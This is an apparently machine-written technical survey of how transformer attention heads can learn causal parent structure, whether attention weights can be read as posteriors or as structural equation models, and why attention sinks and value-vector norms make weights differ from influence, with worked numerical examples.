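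M is the joint distribution that the K parents should have. It comes from a long chain in which each position's parents are the K positions before it, and μ gives the frequencies of single symbols in that chain. In the example, neighbours in such a chain agree 60% of the time, so the two parents do too.

The kernel-guided mutual information (KG-MI) reweights the terms of an ordinary f-mutual information. If P(x) is the probability that position j holds x, P(y) the probability that position i holds y, and P(x,y) their joint probability, then

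$$\tilde I^{\ell}_f(X_i;X_j)=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{x,y}\frac{P(x)\,\pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)}{P(x,y)}\;P(x)P(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}\right)\right].$$

The first fraction is the joint probability that the pair would have if j were the ℓ-th parent, divided by its actual joint probability. If j is that parent, the fraction is 1 and KG-MI equals the ordinary MI. KG-MI is zero when the two positions are independent, because f(1) = 0. The new objective is the same as before, except that head ℓ uses its own table of KG-MI values.

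With the KL choice, f(t) = t log t, KG-MI is the average PMI of the pair, but with the averaging done under the kernel's distribution instead of the true one. Let Qˡ(x,y) = μ(x)πˡ(y | x) be the joint distribution that head ℓ looks for. If every position has the same symbol frequencies μ, the logarithm splits into two parts:

$$\tilde I^{\ell}_{\mathrm{KL}}(X_i;X_j)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[D\big(Q^{\ell}\,\|\,\mu\times\mu\big)-D\big(Q^{\ell}\,\|\,P(X_j,X_i)\big)\Big]$$

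Only the last term depends on j, so head ℓ gives its highest score to the position whose joint distribution with the child is closest to Qˡ in KL divergence. The ℓ-th parent should match Qˡ exactly, which gives a divergence of zero, the lowest possible value. In the example, the target for head 1 is a position that agrees with the child 76% of the time, and the target for head 2 is one that agrees 60% of the time.

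| Score for position 3 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MI, both heads | 0.205 bits | 0.029 bits | position 1 |
| KL version of KG-MI, head 1 | 0.205 bits | 0.123 bits | position 1 |
| KL version of KG-MI, head 2 | −0.061 bits | 0.029 bits | position 2 |

Head 2 gives position 1 a negative score because that position depends on the child much more strongly than head 2 predicts. So KG-MI, like PMI, can be negative.

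The method assumes that different parents have distinct marginal kernels. This excludes exclusive-or, because each parent alone gives no information about the child, so the kernels are all the same. It also excludes any rule that treats two binary parents alike, such as a noisy version of "1 if either parent is 1". Both heads would then have the same table of scores, as in head collapse.

### How long training takes

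The gradient has the same form as in the single-parent case, but with KG-MI scores instead of the entries gᵢⱼ. With learning rate η, Cheng and colleagues prove that head ℓ gives its top-scoring position at least 1 − ε of the weight in row i after about

$$\frac{4KT}{\eta\Delta}\left(i\log i+\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon\right)$$

steps. The first term in brackets covers the time until the top position has half the weight, and the second covers the rest. Δ is the information gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest scores in the row. The proof requires the errors in the estimated scores to be below a quarter of this gap. For the last position in a sequence, the bound grows as T² log T. In the experiments, training time was indeed proportional to T² log T and to 1/Δ.

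Positions without parents have true scores of zero, so only estimation errors move their attention. The theorem limits how far these rows drift from even weights in the time the other rows need to learn. If training continued much longer, such a row could concentrate its attention on the position with the largest error, which would look like a true link.

### The choice of f

The theorem on attention shows only that each head finds the position with its highest score. Cheng and colleagues prove that this position is the right parent for the KL version. They note that other choices of f have no such guarantee, but report that the chi-squared version also recovered their ten-position graph.

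In the two-parent example, the chi-squared version fails. With two equally common symbols, its score is (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a is the agreement rate in the head's kernel and b is the actual rate. Head 2's kernel has a rate of 60%, so its scores are 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.104 for position 1 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.040 for position 2. Head 1 also scores position 1 higher, so the heads collapse again. This happens whenever both kernels have agreement rates above 50%, because the score then increases with the actual agreement rate, even when that rate is a worse match to the kernel.

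The choice of f also affects training speed by changing the information gap. Cheng and colleagues compared the KL, Hellinger and two chi-squared versions on ten positions, and the versions with larger gaps converged faster. Of the three versions they compared on sequences of 100 positions, chi-squared had the largest gap and was the fastest, while KL, the only version guaranteed to find the right parents, was the slowest.

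### When parents depend on each other

The proof for the KL version also assumes that the ℓ-th parent and its child have the joint distribution Qˡ. This is true if every set of parents has the joint distribution M, as in a chain where each position depends on the K before it. Cheng and colleagues prove the supporting results for such a chain and state that they extend to general DAGs. But in a general DAG, one of a position's parents can also be a parent of another of its parents, which makes those two parents more dependent than they would be under M.

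The paper's ten-position graph has such a case. Position 3 has parents 1 and 2, and position 4 has parents 1 and 3. Under the rule from the example, positions 1 and 3 agree 76% of the time, but M requires 60%. This changes how often position 4 agrees with each of its parents. A direct calculation gives the following KL scores.

| Relation to position 4 | Position 1 (parent) | Position 2 (not a parent) | Position 3 (parent) |
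|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 77.6% | 56% | 68% |
| Score from head 1 | 0.204 bits | 0.080 bits | 0.183 bits |
| Score from head 2 | −0.083 bits | 0.024 bits | 0.009 bits |

Head 1 correctly selects position 1. Head 2 selects the position whose agreement best matches 60%, so it picks position 2 (56%) over position 3 (68%). This adds a false link and misses a true one, even with exact probabilities and unlimited training. The rule meets the stated conditions because all its probabilities are positive and its two marginal kernels differ.

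The theorem therefore doesn't hold for every DAG. It holds when all sets of parents have the joint distribution M, and it can hold in other cases if the mismatch is small enough. The KL version recovered all the links of this graph under the paper's three-symbol rule, so whether the method fails depends on the rule as well as the graph.

Plain MI would have ranked the parents of position 4 correctly, with 0.233 and 0.096 bits for the true parents and 0.010 for position 2. But choosing the two positions with the highest MI isn't always reliable either, because a near-copy of a strong parent can outrank a weak parent. When the order is known, conditioning on all the other earlier positions is more reliable but needs much more data.

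### The comparison with other methods

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with five others on five datasets of 10,000 samples each. Two of the graph's ten positions were roots, and the other eight had two parents each, making 16 links. The sequences used three symbols and all followed the same rule. The table gives the average F1 score, which balances the share of reported links that are real against the share of real links found, and the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of wrong links.

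| Method | F1 | SHD | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 0.210 | 22.2 | 7.279 |
| PC | 0.267 | 11.6 | 0.096 |
| MMHC | 0.581 | 6.0 | 1.830 |
| Hill climbing | 1.000 | 0 | 1.134 |
| A* search | 1.000 | 0 | 1.113 |
| KL version of KG-MI | 1.000 | 0 | 0.057 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because two other methods also made no mistakes: hill climbing, which improves a graph one link at a time, and A* search, which looks for the best-scoring graph. Both had the correct order of the positions but not the marginal kernels, so the data and the order were enough to find the graph.

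The weaker results also have other explanations. The paper doesn't say that PC or MMHC received the order, and without it many directions may be impossible to determine. NOTEARS received the order, but it fits a linear model, which suits numbers better than arbitrary symbols. It made 22.2 errors, more than the 16 it would have made by reporting no links.

KG-MI was about 20 times faster than the other two methods with perfect scores. But the paper doesn't specify whether its running time includes computing the KG-MI scores, which is most of the statistical work.

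Another experiment used a graph in which positions had zero, one or two parents. At two of the positions with one parent, both heads attended to that parent. At a third, one head attended to the parent and the other spread its attention over irrelevant positions. Counting one parent per head would give the wrong number in all three cases, although the links can still be recovered from the heads that concentrate their attention.

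### What attention contributes

In this method, the attention weights depend only on the positions, and the objective is a weighted sum of scores computed in advance. For each head and each row, training finds the largest score, which one could read directly from the table of scores without a transformer. The experiments therefore test KG-MI as a way to score links, but provide little evidence about whether attention can discover dependencies by itself. In the single-parent theorem, by contrast, the MI came from the gradient of a prediction loss.

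The scores also require information that a user would rarely have. A marginal kernel describes how a child depends on one of its parents, and estimating it normally requires knowing which positions are parents and which are children. For the chi-squared version, Cheng and colleagues solve this by appending K random tokens to each sequence, followed by one token that the rule generates from them. These tokens serve as a labelled example, as the final token and the target did in the single-parent task. The paper describes no such estimator for the KL version, and its attention maps for it use exact scores computed from the true probabilities.

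### Heads that separate without guidance

Training a model to predict tokens should favor heads that copy different parents, because if two heads copy the same parent, the model can't distinguish contexts that differ only in another parent. Nichani and colleagues tested this on a task in which every position has either no parents or k, using the two-layer model from their single-parent work with k heads in the first layer.

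They first show how such a model could solve the task. Head ℓ copies the ℓ-th parent of each position, and the final position collects the parents of the target. The second layer then works as it does with one parent, except that all k copied tokens must match.

Training produced this solution on three graphs. In two of them, each position depended on the previous two or the previous three. In the other, position i depended on the position before it and on one about halfway back to the start. Each head learned one parent per position, without kernels or an MI table. The heads had to start from small random weights, because identical heads receive identical gradients and would stay identical. The evidence is attention maps for these three graphs, and Nichani and colleagues leave a proof to future work.

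*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) also found that several heads helped, in a task where each token depends on the two before it. Models with three heads per layer first learned the frequencies of single symbols, then the dependence on one earlier token, and finally the dependence on two. Long plateaus separated these stages. Models with one head per layer learned the dependence on one earlier token but never the dependence on two.

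### How far proofs explain the separation

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen and colleagues prove a result for positions with several parents at fixed distances, such as one and three places back. Their model has one first-layer head for each distance in a window, and a feed-forward network learns to use the set of heads with the highest modified chi-squared MI. This measure multiplies the information from each combination of tokens by how common that combination is. The weighting penalises large sets, whose combinations are rarer and so harder to find again in the same sequence.

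Because this criterion scores whole sets, it can detect an exclusive-or, which KG-MI cannot. But the set it selects may not be the true parents, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a proxy for them. Suppose each token is the exclusive-or of the two before it, with a 10% chance of a flip. The true parents score 0.16 as a pair, but the token three places back, which isn't a parent, scores 0.205 on its own. Applying the rule twice cancels the token two places back, so tokens three places apart agree 82% of the time. A single token also has fewer possible values than a pair, so the criterion penalises it less.

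The proof doesn't explain how the heads separate, because it assigns a distance to each head in advance. With at least two heads, each head must start with more than 98% of its attention on its assigned distance, a much stronger condition than the slight break in symmetry that the proof describes. *What One Cannot, Two Can* makes a similar assumption in its convergence result for tokens with several parents, where one of the two first-layer heads is already optimal and only the other has to learn.

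*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies how much data attention heads need to specialise. In its simplified task, a single attention layer must find the one token in a sequence that contains a signal, and different heads can learn different hidden features of that signal. The heads begin to specialise once the number of training sequences passes a sharp threshold. When the features differ in strength, the heads learn the strongest first, and each weaker one requires more data. The analysis relies on an unproved assumption from statistical physics, but simulations support its predictions.

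Catteau and colleagues found that when there is little data and regularisation (the penalty on large weights) is weak, the heads can differ without having learned separate features. The differences come from chance patterns in the training sample. Two heads with different attention maps are therefore not enough to show that a position has two parents.

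## Can attention be read as a probability over edges or as a structural equation model?

A head that splits its attention between two positions may be combining two parents, or its weights may reflect uncertainty about which of the two is the only parent. The weights alone don't show which is true, so we need a theory of what they represent. One theory is that each row of weights is a probability distribution over which position links to the row's own position. Another is that the whole attention matrix is part of a linear structural equation model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise.

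### A row of weights as a posterior

Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention*, derive attention weights from Bayes' rule. They assume that each position i has exactly one source, Eᵢ, which we don't know. Before we look at the vectors, every available position is equally likely to be the source. Each possible link also has an edge potential ψᵢⱼ, a number that depends on the vectors at its two ends and raises or lowers the link's probability. The posterior, which is the probability of each link once we know the vectors, is

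$$P(E_i=j\mid x)=\frac{P(E_i=j)\,e^{\psi_{ij}}}{\sum_m P(E_i=m)\,e^{\psi_{im}}}.$$

The uniform prior cancels, so the posterior is a softmax of ψᵢⱼ over j. If ψᵢⱼ is the scaled dot product of query and key, the posterior equals the attention weight αᵢⱼ. If a link from j passes the value vⱼ to i, the head's output Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ is the expected value vector that i receives under this posterior.

For example, suppose position 3 may have a link from position 1, position 2 or itself, and the exponentials of the three potentials are 2, 6 and 1. With a uniform prior, the posterior is 2/9, 6/9 and 1/9, or about 0.22, 0.67 and 0.11. If the values at the three positions are 4, 1 and −2, the output is their weighted average, 1.33, which differs from the value any single link would give. A prior of 60% for position 1 and 20% for each of the others would change the posterior to 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. Ordinary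 attention has no separate term for such a prior, so the scores have to include any preference.

Under these assumptions, a position can't have two parents, so an even split between two positions can only mean that either could be the source. Singh and Buckley show that if every source instead picks one receiver, the softmax runs down the columns, as in slot attention, a method for grouping parts of an image into objects. Attention rows therefore sum to 1 because of an assumption about the graph, and the sum isn't evidence of how many parents a position really has.

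### Attention over whole trees

Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Attention Networks*, had already described ordinary attention as an average over one hidden choice. They then replaced that choice with a hidden structure, such as a tree, in which the links must be compatible with each other.

Ordinary attention doesn't ensure this, because it computes each row separately. Suppose two words each give a weight of 0.6 to the other and 0.4 to a root symbol at the top of the tree. If the rows are independent, there is a 0.36 probability that each word is the other's parent, but a tree can't contain such a loop. The three remaining combinations have probabilities of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, which total 0.64. Ruling out the loop lowers the probability that the second word is the parent of the first from 0.6 to 0.24/0.64 = 0.375.

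Kim and colleagues build this correction into a layer for whole sentences. The layer gives each allowed tree a probability. A link's attention weight is the total probability of the trees that contain it. The number of trees grows exponentially with sentence length, but a standard parsing algorithm computes all the weights in time proportional to the cube of the length. Every step is differentiable, so the layer can train with the rest of the network.

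They tested it on a task with a known tree, converting formulas such as (+ 15 7) to (15 + 7). The training formulas had two to four levels of nesting. The table shows the average percentage of the output that was correct before the first error.

| Levels of nesting | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree attention | 99.2 | 87.0 | 64.5 | 30.8 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary attention | 87.4 | 49.6 | 23.3 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
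| No attention | 7.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The tree constraint helped at every depth, including the two absent from training. The gain was much smaller on the language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy rose from 86.2% to 86.8%. Pretraining the layer on annotated parse trees raised it only to 86.5%.

Another experiment shows that a model can predict well with the wrong distribution over structures. On question-answering tasks with known supporting facts, a structured model selected the exact sequence of facts 53.7% of the time, against 39.6% for ordinary attention, though their answers were about equally accurate (81.0% and 81.4%). On one deduction task, three models answered every question correctly but selected the right facts only 51% to 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues explain that one correct fact is often enough to answer the question.

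### When are the weights the right probabilities?

Any row of non-negative numbers that sums to 1 can count as a probability distribution, so the posterior interpretation is partly a matter of definition. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out what more it would take for the weights to be correct. His analysis, which builds on earlier probabilistic models, assumes that source j produces a query by adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² to its key kⱼ. The log-likelihood of query q is then

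$$\log p(q\mid j)=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

If σ² = √d, the first term is the usual attention score. The second term, which standard attention lacks, penalises keys with large norms. Singh and Buckley's derivation avoids this term by using a single normalising constant for all links instead of a separate likelihood for each.

The weights equal the posterior if all keys have the same length and the prior is uniform, or if the prior favours longer keys by exactly enough to cancel the penalty. For instance, let d = 4, so σ² = 2, and suppose two keys have the same dot product with the query but squared lengths of 4 and 8. Attention gives them equal weight, whereas a uniform prior would give a posterior of 73% for the shorter key and 27% for the longer one. For the equal weights to match the posterior, the prior would have to favour the longer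 key by 73 to 27.

We can describe any row of attention weights as an exact posterior in some model, because a suitable prior always exists. We can test this description only when the data have a known hidden source, because we can then calculate the posterior over that source independently.

Chedid also bounds the damage from incorrect weights. If p is the true posterior and no value vector is longer than B, then

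$$\Big\|\sum_j\alpha_jv_j-\sum_jp_jv_j\Big\|\le B\sum_j|\alpha_j-p_j|\le B\sqrt{2\,D(p\,\|\,\alpha)},$$

with the KL divergence in nats. The first step is the triangle inequality and the second is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. Suppose the true posterior is 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the values are 1 and −1. The output is then 0.6 instead of 0.8. The divergence is 0.037 nats, so the bound allows an error of 0.27, slightly more than the actual 0.2.

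The bound doesn't hold in reverse. If two sources have the same value vector, the split of weight between them can be badly wrong without changing the output, so an accurate output is weak evidence of accurate weights.

Even if the attention weights exactly match the probability of each source, the prediction can still be wrong. A transformer averages the values before making a prediction, while Bayesian inference makes a prediction for each source and then averages the predictions. If two equally likely sources have values of −1 and 1 and the next step squares its input, averaging first gives 0 and averaging last gives 1. Chedid notes that the two methods agree if each value vector is already the distribution of the next token given that source.

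### Models that weigh rival graphs within a prompt

Nichani and colleagues' model stores one graph in its weights, so its first-layer attention cannot represent uncertainty about a particular sequence's graph. Two later studies vary the graph and compare trained models with the true posterior.

In the task of D'Angelo and colleagues, each token depends on the token k places back. The lag k changes from sequence to sequence, but the transition table stays the same, so training can store the table and leave only the lag to infer. The best possible prediction is a Bayesian model average, which weights the prediction for each lag by that lag's posterior probability. D'Angelo and colleagues construct a three-layer transformer for the task. With possible lags of 1, 2 and 3, it works as follows:

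1. In the first layer, each position divides its attention among the three tokens before it, in proportion to the probability that each would give to the current token.
2. The heads of the second layer collect these weights from the whole sequence.
3. The third layer averages the collected weights for each lag and applies a softmax to the averages. It then copies mainly the token at the lag with the highest average.

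This mechanism is called a selective induction head. The first layer's weights are the posterior probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the lags after one new token, starting from a uniform prior. The third layer averages the evidence from successive tokens, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply it, so the third layer's weights are not posteriors.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are two possible lags and tokens flip 10% of the time. Each token that fits one lag but not the other multiplies the odds by 9. If the better lag is ahead by one such token after 10 tokens, the odds are 9 to 1. If it is ahead by ten after 100 tokens, they are about 3.5 billion to 1. The average is the same in both cases, so the constructed layer gives the same odds for both, about 3,000 to 1 with the softmax sharpness of 100 that D'Angelo and colleagues used. Those odds are far too high for the short sequence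 and too low for the long one.

In trained three-layer models, the first- and third-layer attention maps were very similar to those of the construction. The third layer put nearly all its weight on a single position, so a weight near 1 meant that this lag had the highest score, not that it was almost certainly correct. The models predicted about as well as a method that always chooses the most likely lag. With only two possible lags, they came closer to the full Bayesian average in short sequences. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads tried. D'Angelo and colleagues have proved only for special cases, including two lags, that the averages favour the right lag, but simulations support the general claim.

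Wei and colleagues study a task in which attention can match the posterior exactly. Each prompt contains L example sequences with the same hidden tree, followed by a new sequence to predict. The parent of each position is a random earlier position, and the transition rule π is the same in all prompts. The posterior is

$$P(\mathrm{pa}(i)=j\mid\text{examples})=\frac{\exp\sum_{l}\log\pi(x_i^l\mid x_j^l)}{\sum_{m<i}\exp\sum_{l}\log\pi(x_i^l\mid x_m^l)},$$

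where xᵢˡ is the token at position i in example l. This is a softmax over sums, which two layers can compute. Each first-layer head copies the token that position i held in one of the earlier examples. The second layer then compares these tokens with those at each candidate position, using a table of log π. With 10% flips and three examples, suppose that position 3 matches position 2 every time and position 1 twice. The odds are 9 to 1, so the second layer should give position 2 a weight of 0.9.

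Training led to nearly this solution. The second-layer maps showed the hidden trees, and the learned comparison table was close to log π. The tables can differ by any amount that depends only on the child's token, since this shifts the scores of all its candidate parents equally and the softmax cancels it. After Wei and colleagues removed this difference by normalising each column, the average error was below 0.05 per column. The loss for choosing parents fell to slightly above that of the exact posterior. Standard transformers with feed-forward layers learned the same kind of attention pattern.

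This is the best evidence for the posterior interpretation, because the comparison covers the probabilities as well as the choice of parent. But the task is designed so that every position after the first has exactly one parent, which is the softmax's main assumption.

The agreement was weaker when the tokens were continuous vectors with Gaussian noise. The correct score then includes the squared length of the candidate parent's vector, which this model's dot products cannot produce. The same kind of term makes attention differ from the posterior in Chedid's analysis. The model chose parents noticeably less well than the exact method when it had few examples, but about equally well when it had nearly 20.

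### Attention as a linear structural equation model

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, start from a linear structural equation model,

$$X=GX+\Lambda U,\qquad\text{so}\qquad X=(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U.$$

Here Gᵢⱼ is the strength of the direct link from j to i, U contains independent noise, and the diagonal matrix Λ scales the noise. The inverse (I − G)⁻¹ equals I + G + G² + …, which sums the effects along all directed paths. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, where both links have a strength of 0.5, the third row of the inverse is 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The first entry is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 because X₁ affects X₃ through X₂.

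The output of an attention head, Z = AV, has the same form, with the attention matrix A in place of (I − G)⁻¹Λ and the values V in place of the noise. An attention weight then measures the total effect of one position on another, including indirect effects. If we rescale the chain's third row to sum to 1, we get attention weights of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. Position 3 attends to position 1 with weight 0.14, although no link joins them. In the posterior interpretation, this weight would be the probability of a direct link.

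To recover the direct links, Rohekar and colleagues propose a method called attention-based causal discovery (ABCD):

1. Run a trained transformer on one sequence and take the attention matrix A from the last layer.
2. Compute AAᵀ as the covariance matrix of the outputs, and convert it to correlations.
3. Use partial correlations to test whether pairs of positions are independent given others.
4. Pass the results to a causal discovery algorithm similar to PC that also allows for hidden common causes.

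In the chain, with Λ = I, the covariances are 0.25 between X₁ and X₃, 0.5 between X₁ and X₂, and 0.625 between X₂ and X₃, and the variance of X₂ is 1.25. Given X₂, the covariance of X₁ and X₃ is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.625/1.25 = 0, so the method correctly removes the link between them. Rescaling the rows to sum to 1 doesn't change the correlations, so the attention matrix gives the same answer.

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, the true graph of a sequence is among the equivalent graphs that ABCD finds. The theorem requires that a structural causal model generated each sequence, that faithfulness holds, and that each output vector in the last layer uniquely identifies its input token. The last assumption is the proof's basis for inferring that the output vectors have the same causal graph as the tokens.

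### Problems with the covariance argument

That inference is invalid because recoding each token one-to-one preserves independences across many sequences, but AAᵀ is meant to describe covariance across the value dimensions of a single sequence. For a counterexample, suppose that the earlier layers do all the mixing, and in the last layer each position attends only to itself. The outputs can still identify their tokens, but A and AAᵀ are both the identity matrix, so ABCD finds no links, however dependent the tokens are.

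The formula AAᵀ also requires the values at different positions to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. In general, the covariance of the outputs is AC_VAᵀ, where C_V is the covariance of the values. Rohekar and colleagues justify setting C_V to the identity by citing the central limit theorem and the independence of the columns of the value matrix. But the central limit theorem concerns the shape of a distribution, and Gaussian variables can still be correlated. Even if the value matrix were completely random, C_V would be proportional to HHᵀ, where the rows of H are the token vectors that enter the layer. It would be proportional to the identity only if these vectors were orthogonal and equally long. Repeated words or any mixing in earlier layers can easily violate this condition. Measuring C_V from the actual values would avoid assuming that it is the identity.

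Finding a linear model that matches the covariance is not evidence for the interpretation, because one always exists. For any ordering of the variables, a full-rank covariance matrix equals LLᵀ for some lower-triangular matrix L, and every such L corresponds to a linear structural equation model. With three variables, for example, three link strengths and three noise scales can exactly reproduce the six distinct entries of the covariance matrix. Only the missing links can be tested, and for real attention matrices, which links count as missing depends on how small a partial correlation we treat as zero.

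Another problem is that softmax weights are always positive. The entry of AAᵀ for positions i and j is Σₘ αᵢₘαⱼₘ, which measures how much their attention rows overlap. It is positive for every pair, even with a causal mask, because all positions can attend to the first. ABCD therefore cannot represent a position that usually holds the opposite of its parent, which requires a negative correlation. It also cannot represent two exactly independent parents of the same child, such as the two coins in the earlier examples. Partial correlations can still be negative.

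Because of this dependence on overlap, the same matrix also can't be both a table of parents and a table of total effects. In a perfect map of parents for the three-position chain, position 2 attends only to position 1, position 3 only to position 2, and position 1 to itself. The rows for positions 2 and 3 don't overlap, so ABCD finds no correlation between them, even though the map shows the link. Rohekar and colleagues use only the last layer, so their interpretation doesn't conflict with the first-layer maps that Nichani and colleagues found.

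### Explaining predictions

Rohekar and colleagues applied ABCD to two tasks using CLEANN, a procedure that searches for a small set of input tokens whose removal changes the model's prediction. CLEANN adds the prediction to the sequence, recovers a graph, and tests sets of tokens connected to the prediction, starting with the smallest sets.

On film reviews classified by BERT, a masked language model, CLEANN needed an average of 2.82 tokens for 20-token reviews, compared with 5.52 when tokens were chosen by attention weight and 3.62 with a refined version of that search. For 60-token reviews, the averages were 3.53, 13.14 and 6.41, respectively. In one negative review, CLEANN chose "bad" and "but", while the other methods chose "bad" together with "pizza" or "cinema". In a film recommender, CLEANN found a smaller set than the plain attention search in about 25% of sessions and a larger one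 in 10%.

The removals are interventions on the model, so they show that the chosen tokens matter to its predictions, but not that the graph is correct, since neither task has a known causal graph. Some of the advantage may come from testing small sets first. One could isolate the graph's contribution by searching in the same order without it.

### Board games

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, extend the method to GPT models, which use a causal mask. They divide each row of A by its diagonal entry, which produces a triangular matrix with ones on the diagonal, the same form as (I − G)⁻¹. This rescaling leaves all correlations unchanged, so it doesn't affect the independence tests. The mask also gives the tokens an order, which is more useful because it lets the algorithm add them to the graph one at a time.

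They tested the method on Othello and chess, where the rules determine which moves are legal. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) had already studied Othello with a GPT model that had eight layers with eight heads each. The model saw only sequences of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and received no information about the layout of the board.

In a four-move Othello example from the later paper, the recovered graph agrees with the rules. The first move flips a disc that makes the third move possible, and in the graph the first move is the third move's only parent. The fourth move depends on the first two, which are its parents in the graph.

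The main experiment used a GPT model trained on real games and tested it on sequences of random legal moves. Rohekar and colleagues scored their confidence in each recovered graph using the entropy of the p-values from its independence tests. The model was more likely to produce a legal next move when this confidence was high.

The score may therefore help to predict errors, but the correlation is only indirect evidence that the graphs are correct. An unfamiliar sequence could both disrupt the attention pattern and make the next move harder to predict, even if the recovered graph had no causal meaning. Checking the graphs against the rules of Othello, as in the four-move example, is a more direct test, because the rules determine which earlier moves make a later one legal.

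## Why can a position receive much attention and have little influence?

In trained transformers, a larger attention weight often doesn't mean a stronger link, though we assume it does whether we read the weights as probabilities or as link strengths. Many heads give most of their attention to a position that adds almost nothing to the output. A token can also affect the output through positions that seem unconnected to it on the attention map.

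### Short value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head as a sum of weighted vectors,

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),$$

where f(xⱼ) is the vector at position j after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4. The position with a quarter as much attention therefore contributes five times as much.

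To see how often this matters, they measured weights and vector lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator tokens, which mark the end of a paragraph in each passage, received very large weights in many heads but had short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so the two largely cancelled out. It was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Raw weights are therefore most misleading for a few special kinds of token. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare words but similar weights, so BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words through the vectors rather than the attention weights.

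Kobayashi and colleagues tested a translation model against links that people had marked between German and English words. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest attention weight, then to the one with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using vector lengths, compared with 21.0% for a standard word-alignment program. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so choosing the right layer mattered much more than correcting for length. These figures are for links between the German word and the English word the model had just read. For the English word it was about to write, the error rates in the best layers were 47.7% and 41.4%.

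Length is only a partial correction because it doesn't account for direction. Two vectors of length 2 with equal weights cancel if they point in opposite directions. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use, or it may be the same for every input and so carry no information about the sequence.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position that attracts a large share of attention whatever the text contains. In models that read from left to right, it is usually the first position, which often holds a special token that marks the beginning of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured what proportion of heads in three Llama 3.1 models gave this token at least 80% of their attention on average. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405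 billion. Most attention maps from the largest model would thus show strong links to a token that is the same in every text.

One head in another model, Gemma 7B, uses the first token as a sink. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head has almost no effect when it puts a large weight on the first token.

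A head needs such a position because its softmax weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a simple task. Each sequence has a beginning token, one trigger token at a random position, and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the first, and at every other position it must output zero.

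The argument is easiest to follow for a single layer and the first three positions:

1. Position 1 can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. Its output must be nearly zero, so its value vector must be too.
2. If position 2 is not the trigger, its output is roughly its own value vector times the weight it gives itself. One of these must be nearly zero.
3. If the vector were nearly zero, a trigger at position 3 would have no access to the content of position 2 and would get the average wrong.
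4. Position 2 must therefore give itself almost no weight, which leaves nearly all its attention for position 1.

Ran-Milo extends the argument to every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. When Ran-Milo trained such models, sinks formed, but not in every layer or at every position. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to 1, solves the task without a sink.

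Changes to larger models support the same explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, without normalising the weights, in models with a billion parameters. The proportion of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept softmax but added a gate, which multiplies a head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers depend on the current position, so the gate can switch a head off there without a sink. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate also lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.03 to 5.76.

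Language models can therefore work well without sinks. But attention weights still don't equal influence in a gated model, because a head may attend sharply to one token while its gate is nearly closed. Anyone reading a gated model's attention map has to consider the gate as well as the value vectors.

In softmax models, attention sinks form in the early layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token was low in the initial layers and rose sharply at around layer 2, where the vector representing that token also became much longer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the extreme values in sink tokens' representations to a few early feed-forward blocks. The normalisation step before attention then turns different sink tokens into nearly the same vector. Their keys are therefore almost identical from one text to the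 next, so the large attention weights depend little on which tokens are in those positions.

### What happens without the sink

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also stop deep models from mixing information between positions too much. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the beginning token. They also trained small models on equal amounts of text but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and became more common with longer contexts, which have more positions to mix.

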